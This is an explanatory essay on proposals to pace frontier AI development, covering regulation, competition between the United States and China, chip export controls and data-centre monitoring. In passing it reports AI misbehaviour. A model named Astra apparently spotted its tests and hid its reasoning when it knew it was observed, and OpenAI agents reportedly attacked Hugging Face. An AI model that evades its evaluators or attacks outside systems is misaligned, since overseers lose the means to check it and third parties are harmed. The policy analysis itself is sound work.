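In June Amodei had compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

The November essay goes further and asks Congress to require risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test and audit models. Every company would have to allow embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does. Even companies that complied with the law would be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

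Amodei's last two proposals would slow the development of more capable models. The first would make a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The second would either limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until safety measures had caught up. He prefers the thresholds and would let the agency set them.

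Like Anthropic's own 14-day wait, this wait would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. However fast AI becomes, a developer that must wait 60 days at each step can complete at most six steps a year, and one that must wait 90 days at most four. A developer could try to escape the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant", so the definition of that word would be as important as the number of days.

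Amodei is asking for a law that would require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic can accept the longer wait because its rivals would have to wait just as long.

### OpenAI's capability limits

Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours later. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. For the first, it would have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

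OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* words and gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *pN*. Its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pN*)^(−1/*N*).

A language model with lower perplexity predicts text better. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

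A threshold based on a single number would be easy to state but hard to enforce. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different companies' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stop at the threshold and keep making its models more capable by training them to reason better. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

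OpenAI's essay doesn't explain where the first limit should be, who would check it, what would happen to a company that ignored it, or what role the government would have. It is vaguer on these points than the company's earlier proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability and an international authority to inspect systems and require audits.

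| Rule or proposal | Status | Who checks | Power to stop a model | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | AI Office | Can remove it from the EU market | None |
| SB 53 | In force | California | None | None |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | New York | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Emergency restrictions | None |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Agencies or licensed testers, and resident evaluators | Before training or release | Waiting periods, capability thresholds |
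| OpenAI's limits | Proposal | Nobody named | Not specified | Capability thresholds |

A law that limited pace would need a reliable way to measure it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Within one country, evaluators stationed at a company could solve much of this problem by examining its computing records. Amodei's speed limits depend on these evaluators, because a regulator could not enforce the limits from an office in Washington.

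Tests of finished models are becoming less reliable too. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A law could have made OpenAI wait, but only if it required evidence that the model was safe, rather than requiring regulators to prove that it was dangerous.

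### Who gains from the rules

Critics suspect regulatory capture when AI companies ask for regulation. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economist George Stigler gave this suspicion a theoretical basis half a century ago, when he argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's leaked draft showed that it was also helping to write the rules it would have to follow.

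Albergotti replies that Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear the technology. They may, but sincere people can still support rules that favour their company. The economist Alex Tabarrok has a better answer, reported by UA.News. He argues that industries usually capture regulation over many years and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and mostly distrust the companies.

The content of the proposals is a better basis for judging them than the motives behind them. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with the law, and states to be free to go further. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite. His strictest rules would also fall mainly on the few companies at the frontier. But he would leave the exact thresholds to an agency, which companies could influence later with much less public attention. If a company would benefit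 from its own proposal, that is a reason to read the proposal closely but not to reject it, since the public also gained from the limits on CFCs that benefited DuPont.

### Costs for smaller developers

Compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue at small companies. Suppose that audits and the staff to support them cost a developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.04% of $50 billion in revenue, but 4% of $500 million. The June draft would have required audits of companies with revenue of $500 million or more. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous verification only of companies above $5 billion, so if that requirement also cost $20 million, it would take at most 0.4% of a company's revenue.

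Amuse thinks the main danger is a shortage of verifiers. If only a few organisations were qualified, established developers could book them up while newcomers ran out of money waiting. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, to examine the market for verifiers every year, but this would not itself increase the number of verifiers.

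Good evidence on the cost of compliance is scarce, because the EU could not enforce its rules before August and the American bills are not law. According to thezvi, the major developers already test their models before release and use outside testers. A rule that requires what they already do would add little to their costs and more to those of newcomers. It also wouldn't make the major developers much more careful unless the tests became stricter or a regulator could act on the results.

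### Slow laws and a fast technology

Amodei concedes that Congress can take several years to act and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not punish a frontier developer under it until August 2026. A detailed rule written in 2024 might have required tests for the wrong dangers.

The usual remedy is to put the aim into law and leave the methods to people who can change them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because verifiers could keep improving their tests, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. This would make the rules more flexible, but developers might choose the most lenient verifier, so the government would have to inspect verifiers carefully enough to prevent that. Amodei's plan has a similar weakness, because an agency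 able to raise a capability threshold quickly could also raise it too soon under pressure.

### What a delay would give up

Slower development also delays any benefits new models would bring. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. Rodriguez replies that under a limit on new models, people could still use today's, which they have barely begun to exploit.

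That reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Suppose a rule delays a new model by three months, so society loses a quarter of the model's yearly benefits. If a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as the model does good in a year, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. If a catastrophe would do only ten times as much harm, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 2.5 percentage points. People who disagree about pacing AI often disagree about how the harm compares with the benefits and how much a delay would lower the risk, and nobody can measure either well.

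Fist and Khan therefore recommend preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. They favour measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Resident evaluators and incident reports qualify, and they would let the government see when a slowdown was necessary. A 90-day wait does not qualify, because it would delay every developer from the first model onwards, whether or not the model was dangerous.

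## Competition between the United States and China

Amodei's proposed waiting period would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not a developer in Beijing that sells nothing in America. Suppose A and B in the payoff table are now the United States and China. If both are hasty, each gets 2. A law that makes only the United States careful lowers the American payoff to 1 and raises China's to 4.

A national law can bind all American developers equally and still restrain the United States without restraining China. Opponents of such laws therefore make the same replacement argument that people make against refusing AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson made it on CNN the day after Amodei's September essay. He opposed a moratorium, saying China would get ahead, and said the United States would lose the race if Congress hurried to regulate, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*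 (2026).

The payoffs of 1 and 4 are based on three disputable assumptions: that China is close enough to overtake a slower United States, that it wants to, and that the United States loses by slowing down.

### How far behind China is

China has far less computing capacity than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts capacity by owner instead of location, and finds that Chinese companies had just over 5% at the end of 2025 and that their share was falling. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

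Smuggling narrows the gap but does not come close to closing it. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the world has about 20 million and the Chinese companies' 5% is about 1 million. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips raises China's share to about 8%, and adding the highest raises it to about 13%.

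Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Donald Trump said in September that it was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both men had reasons to favor their estimates. Trump was explaining why he would not share technology with China, and Amodei can use a narrow lead to argue for limits on chip sales. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes Chinese models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

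Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model, may explain part of the difference. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

If the accusation is right, an American slowdown would slow China too. Suppose that the United States has a six-month lead and a law cuts its progress to half speed, while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 12 months, and by then the United States has delayed its own progress by six months. Under a milder law, China would take longer to catch up, but the total delay would still be six months, the size of the original lead. Now suppose that Chinese developers depend on American models enough that the law slows them to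 three-quarters speed. China then gains only a quarter of a month each month and needs 24 months to catch up, by which time the United States has delayed its progress by 12 months.

The United States can therefore slow down for a while before it ends up like the careful developer who gets 1. Each 90-day wait would use up at most three months of its lead. A law that keeps adding waits without checking how much of the lead is left is more dangerous.

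### Whether China wants to race

China invests heavily in AI, but not necessarily to build superintelligence first. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the country has increasingly used AI to promote economic growth. It has encouraged businesses to adopt the technology and tried to become self-sufficient in everything from chips to software. A country could pursue these aims without trying to build superintelligence first.

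Over the same period, people in China began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and international coordination. In February 2025 the country launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. But Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models. Its creation is therefore better evidence that China is interested in talks than that it is restraining AI development at home.

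China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow requirements on content and training data, and some have had to undergo a security assessment. The rules do not apply to models that a developer keeps for its own research, and some lawyers read the EU's AI Act just as narrowly. Like the Act, China's rules do not limit the pace of AI development.

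Chinese companies' purchases of American chips are a more practical sign of what the country wants. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the reason was that China is trying to develop its own chips. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would presumably encourage companies to buy every chip they could, so China seems to put independence ahead of speed.

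China is still interested in American chips. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser controls on them were among President Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September. The evidence therefore shows only that China is not doing everything possible to reach the frontier first, not that it is indifferent to getting there.

### Open-weight models

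Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without going through its developer. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people who refuse American AI, or whose government restricts it, have an alternative.

Some American companies already use Chinese models. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said that his company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model because of a safety measure, rather than a boycott or a law. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, its staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that they used an open Chinese model instead.

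A business that switches from ChatGPT to a downloaded open-weight model may pay the model's developer nothing. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. For someone who boycotts OpenAI to reduce funding for frontier development, a free Chinese model is therefore a better alternative than a Claude subscription.

Legislators have difficulty controlling models that anyone can download. Congress can forbid an American developer to release a model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users may be able to remove the model's safeguards. It can still regulate American companies that use or host such models, much as the EU regulates foreign developers that sell there. Such a rule would be hard for a company like Airbnb to evade, but not for a programmer running a model on her own computer.

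A limit on American models could increase demand for Chinese ones. That would give American developers a commercial reason to want similar rules in China, and Chinese developers a commercial reason to oppose them.

### How the two governments answered in September

Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within a day. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to WYSO, and that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. The next day he called the warnings a hoax while on the phone with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who was speaking at a conference. He added that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres.

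Asked about the September essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper efforts to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development, but did not say whether China would consider slowing down. KPBS reports that a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, and that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

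Each side treated the proposal as a way for the other to gain. The Chinese complaint had some basis in the essay, because Amodei had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world and wanted to keep limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He was asking China to cooperate on the pace of AI development while the United States tried to keep China behind. A Chinese official could have believed every warning in the essay and still objected to those terms.

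### What they have agreed since

Despite these statements, the two governments began talks on AI within ten days. Roytburg reports that Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Chinese commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI. The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

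Xi then visited Washington. Just before meeting him, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

At the summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November. It was meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its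 technology to others.

By November Bessent was giving more detail about the dialogue's aims, which included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

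Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology might be "too super". This was a change from September, when he wrote that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. But he gave no details about the guardrails or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

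Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI must not launch major operations by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The two governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance or decided which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

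None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers needed to keep their lead. The incident channel may still be useful, because each government would learn how often the other's models escape or attack something. But a government would have to tell its rival about a failure at home, and it could stay silent without the rival knowing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

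### Three readings of the race

Many people who want to pause AI development accept that the United States would lose by stopping alone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a supporter who keeps proposing an agreement with China and an opponent who keeps responding as if the proposal were for the United States to pause alone. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs. He also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who suggests that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

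On this view, the race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would break an unverified promise if it expected to get away with it, but a treaty with inspections and penalties could hold. If either government kept a promise that it could have secretly broken to its advantage, that would be evidence against this view.

The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the same assumption makes the race self-defeating. A country about to lose might start a war to prevent its rival from finishing. A country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds, and even a democracy that won would have to entrust enormous power to very few people. If this is right, both governments should prefer mutual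 restraint to winning, and the problem is assuring each that the other will hold back.

The payoff table can show how much danger this argument needs. Suppose that if either country races, there is a probability *d* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Racing against a careful rival is then worth 4(1 − *d*) instead of 4, while mutual care is still worth 3. A country that is sure its rival will be careful prefers care if

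3 > 4(1 − *d*),

which requires *d* to be above 25%. Below that, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If *d* is 40%, care is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If *d* is 70%, it needs to be only about 14% sure. But however large *d* is, a country that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too, since it gets 2(1 − *d*) instead of 1 − *d*.

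Each government's choice depends on how much danger it believes there is. A president who thinks that robots will never take over puts *d* near zero, at least for loss of control, and so faces a prisoner's dilemma even if his counterpart is worried. On Katzke and Futerman's reading, shared evidence of danger could therefore do as much as inspections to prevent a race, because it would change which game the two countries think they are playing. Their view predicts that two frightened governments will hold back once each can see the other doing so.

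In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence first, and that Americans who talk as if it were could help to start such a race. If American leaders treat AI as a contest for supremacy and cut off China's access to chips, Chinese leaders have more reason to see it that way too. If he is right, China's effort will respond to American words and actions, and less talk of winning will lead to less racing. The best evidence against his view would be a large superintelligence programme that China began for its own reasons and continued after American leaders softened their tone.

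The events of 2026 don't settle the dispute. Neither government has offered to slow down if the other does, so nobody knows whether such an offer would fail for lack of inspections or succeed with modest reassurance. The low orders for H200 chips and China's emphasis on economic uses support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. So does Johnson and Trump's use of China as a reason not to regulate, because the fear of a race was enough to block a common rule in America regardless of what China was doing.

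Changing the way people talk about China would not end the race between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and investors, and both would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Some Chinese developers also want to match the most capable American models, whatever their government's priorities are.

An offer of conditional restraint would help show which reading is right. For example, Congress could require a 90-day wait that lapsed if China did not adopt a similar rule within a year. The United States would risk losing about three months of its lead during the first wait. If China refused even though it could verify American compliance, the case for the assurance reading would be weaker.

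### Means of equalising across borders

The United States can weaken its rival, the two countries can monitor each other, or a larger group of countries can adopt common standards. The table compares a current example of each.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What outsiders can check | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip export controls | Companies that sell advanced chips or rent out access to them | Trade records, with large gaps | Taking more care with AI, in either country |
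| Monitoring of data centres | Nobody, until there is a treaty | The size and power supply of large sites | Inspections and access to records |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Not decided | Everything so far |

### Chip export controls

Export controls don't require China's consent. The United States forbids companies to sell China any Nvidia chip more advanced than the H200, and on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The new rule addresses a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad.

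Trump has made the replacement argument about these controls, saying in November that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, China will make them itself. But replacement is much slower for chips than for chatbots. Epoch AI finds that China can't make nearly enough chips yet. It estimates that Huawei, which makes many of China's AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would, by Epoch AI's estimate, reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

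Large sales of American chips would add more to China's computing power than Chinese production would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies have so far ordered few, but they could choose to order more.

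Enforcement of chip export controls is imperfect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Comparing trade records can reveal such a gap long after the event, but not who has the chips or what they are training with them.

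Controls also give the United States time, but they do not ensure that anyone uses it for safety. If controls lengthened the American lead from six months to a year, American developers could delay their progress by a year before China caught up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a wider margin takes more precautions. Trump, however, has cited protecting the lead as a reason not to slow down.

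Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China supplies rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs, so it could retaliate. But the United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections. Whether that would be wise depends on how quickly the United States could restore them if China broke the agreement, because it can't take back chips it has already delivered.

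### Monitoring data centres

A treaty could limit the computing power each country uses for training, or require both to wait between generations of models. Each government would then have to know what the other was doing.

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures, and the availability and efficiency of chips. It estimates that the site has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for the computers. The site's capacity is just 7% of that of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China could hardly hide a site as large as Colossus 2 from a similar analysis.

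Smaller sites are harder to identify from a distance. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so a centre with 10,000 of them would need only about 21 megawatts and would be easier to mistake for an ordinary business data centre. A government could spread a forbidden training run across several such sites, although connecting them would make the training slower and less efficient. Remote monitoring is therefore better at detecting the largest projects than at proving that there are no others.

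Alexander's supporter wants a pause to apply only to training, so that people could still use existing models. Countries would give up less under such a treaty, but it would be harder to verify, because inspectors would need computing records or devices attached to the chips to tell training from everyday use. The supporter thinks these inspections would be less intrusive than the monitoring of nuclear weapons. A government worried about espionage might disagree, particularly if its data centres were also used for military work.

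The two countries could prepare for this before they agree to slow down. Alexander's supporter suggests that they build the monitoring system now and agree on a "red line" that would start a pause and on conditions for ending it. If a warning such as a much more serious version of the Hugging Face attack then persuaded both leaders to pause, they would not have to begin by designing inspections. Neither the incident channel nor the Super Intelligence Dialogue has so far included such an agreement.

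### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring in more countries. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will agree on common AI standards at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the standards would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

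According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, few people know what form the compact would take. Burnham is expected to begin with private talks, and will probably do little about it publicly when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as close to a "coalition of the willing", and another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

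Burnham needs the consent of the United States and China, which together have received about 82% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022. Without them, the compact could still matter if its members refused to buy models from developers that failed independent checks, because American and Chinese companies want to sell in member countries. But members would then give up products that their competitors could use, so each would have a reason to leave enforcement to the others.

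Trump is unlikely to support an international compact. At the summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, according to VOA. He may find an agreement with Xi alone easier to accept, since it would not give other governments a say. China may be more willing to join a wider group. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. One founding member, Pakistan, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. A compact that left American chip controls in place would therefore face some of the same objections as Amodei's plan.
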